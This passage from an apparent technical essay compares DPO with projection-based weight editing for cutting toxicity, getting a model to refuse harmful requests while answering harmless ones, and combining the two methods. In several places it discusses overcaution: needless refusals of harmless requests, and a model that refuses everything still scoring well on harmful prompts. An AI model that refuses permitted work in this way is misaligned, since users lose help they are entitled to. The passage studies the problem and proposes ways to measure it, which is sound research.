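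The second developer wants an assistant to refuse harmful requests while answering similar harmless ones. For example, it should decline to write a fake banking page but explain how to recognise one. This is difficult to achieve with a projection because the behaviour depends on the request. Suppose a block writes +2 along a refusal axis for the harmful request and −1 for the harmless one. Deleting the axis sets both values to zero, so this block no longer helps the model to distinguish the requests. DPO can move the values further apart, for example to +3 and −2, if the data contain preference pairs for both kinds of request.

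The published examples do not show that a single edit can make a model refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. The refusals about Wi-Fi and passwords come from a Mistral model that Uppaal and colleagues edited with HH-Golden pairs. The harmless answers, on the history of a swearword and on why slurs hurt people, come from a different Mistral model, edited with the toxicity pairs. The win rates on PKU-SafeRLHF do not show it either, because a model that answered "You can't" to everything might score well on harmful requests.

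DPO is the better choice here, but as in the earlier experiments, it can still make refusals rarer when many pairs contain two refusals, or make answers safe without making them much more helpful. The developer needs some pairs that contrast a refusal with a harmful answer, others that contrast a useful answer with a needless refusal, and a separate test for each kind of request.

DPO is the natural method for making a model more helpful in general. Helpfulness includes following instructions, giving enough detail and getting the facts right, and deleting a small set of directions is unlikely to improve all of these. The main evidence to the contrary is ProFS's win rate on HH-Golden, which shows that removing something from a base model can make a judge prefer its responses, perhaps because the model rambles less. It does not show that the edited model learned to do anything new. DPO also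 had only 500 preference pairs in that test, compared with 200,000 in one version of the Olmo 3 pipeline.

### Using both methods on one model

Uppaal and colleagues, Duan and colleagues and Yang and colleagues all apply DPO and editing to separate copies of a model, so their results do not measure the effect of combining them. The nearest evidence is the ProFS edit of Mistral after supervised fine-tuning, which lowered the model's average on the seven question-answering tests only from 63.6% to 63.2%. An edit can therefore follow gradient training without general damage, but this may not hold after DPO, which builds up opposing contributions that supervised training does not.

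Those contributions make it risky to edit the weights after DPO to change the same behaviour. In the earlier three-neuron example, projecting the block after DPO would stop it from cancelling the toxicity that attention had added, which would undo part of DPO's effect. Whether the edit helps or harms a real model depends on how much toxicity the edited blocks still write and how much they cancel.

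Editing first avoids this problem but may create another. The edited model becomes the reference for DPO, and it seldom writes toxic text. If the rejected responses in the pairs are toxic, DPO lowers the probability of responses that are already unlikely, which is when squeezing is worst. Sampling new pairs from the edited model would reduce this risk.

Combining DPO with weight editing looks more promising when the two methods have different targets. A developer could use DPO for helpfulness and refusals, and an edit for any swearing that remains. The edit should come last, with directions calculated from the DPO model's hidden states, because training shifts them. A test would need four versions of the model: one with neither method, one with DPO alone, one with the edit alone, and one with both. It should score each version on toxicity, helpfulness and needless refusals, since toxicity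 could fall while helpfulness drops or needless refusals rise.
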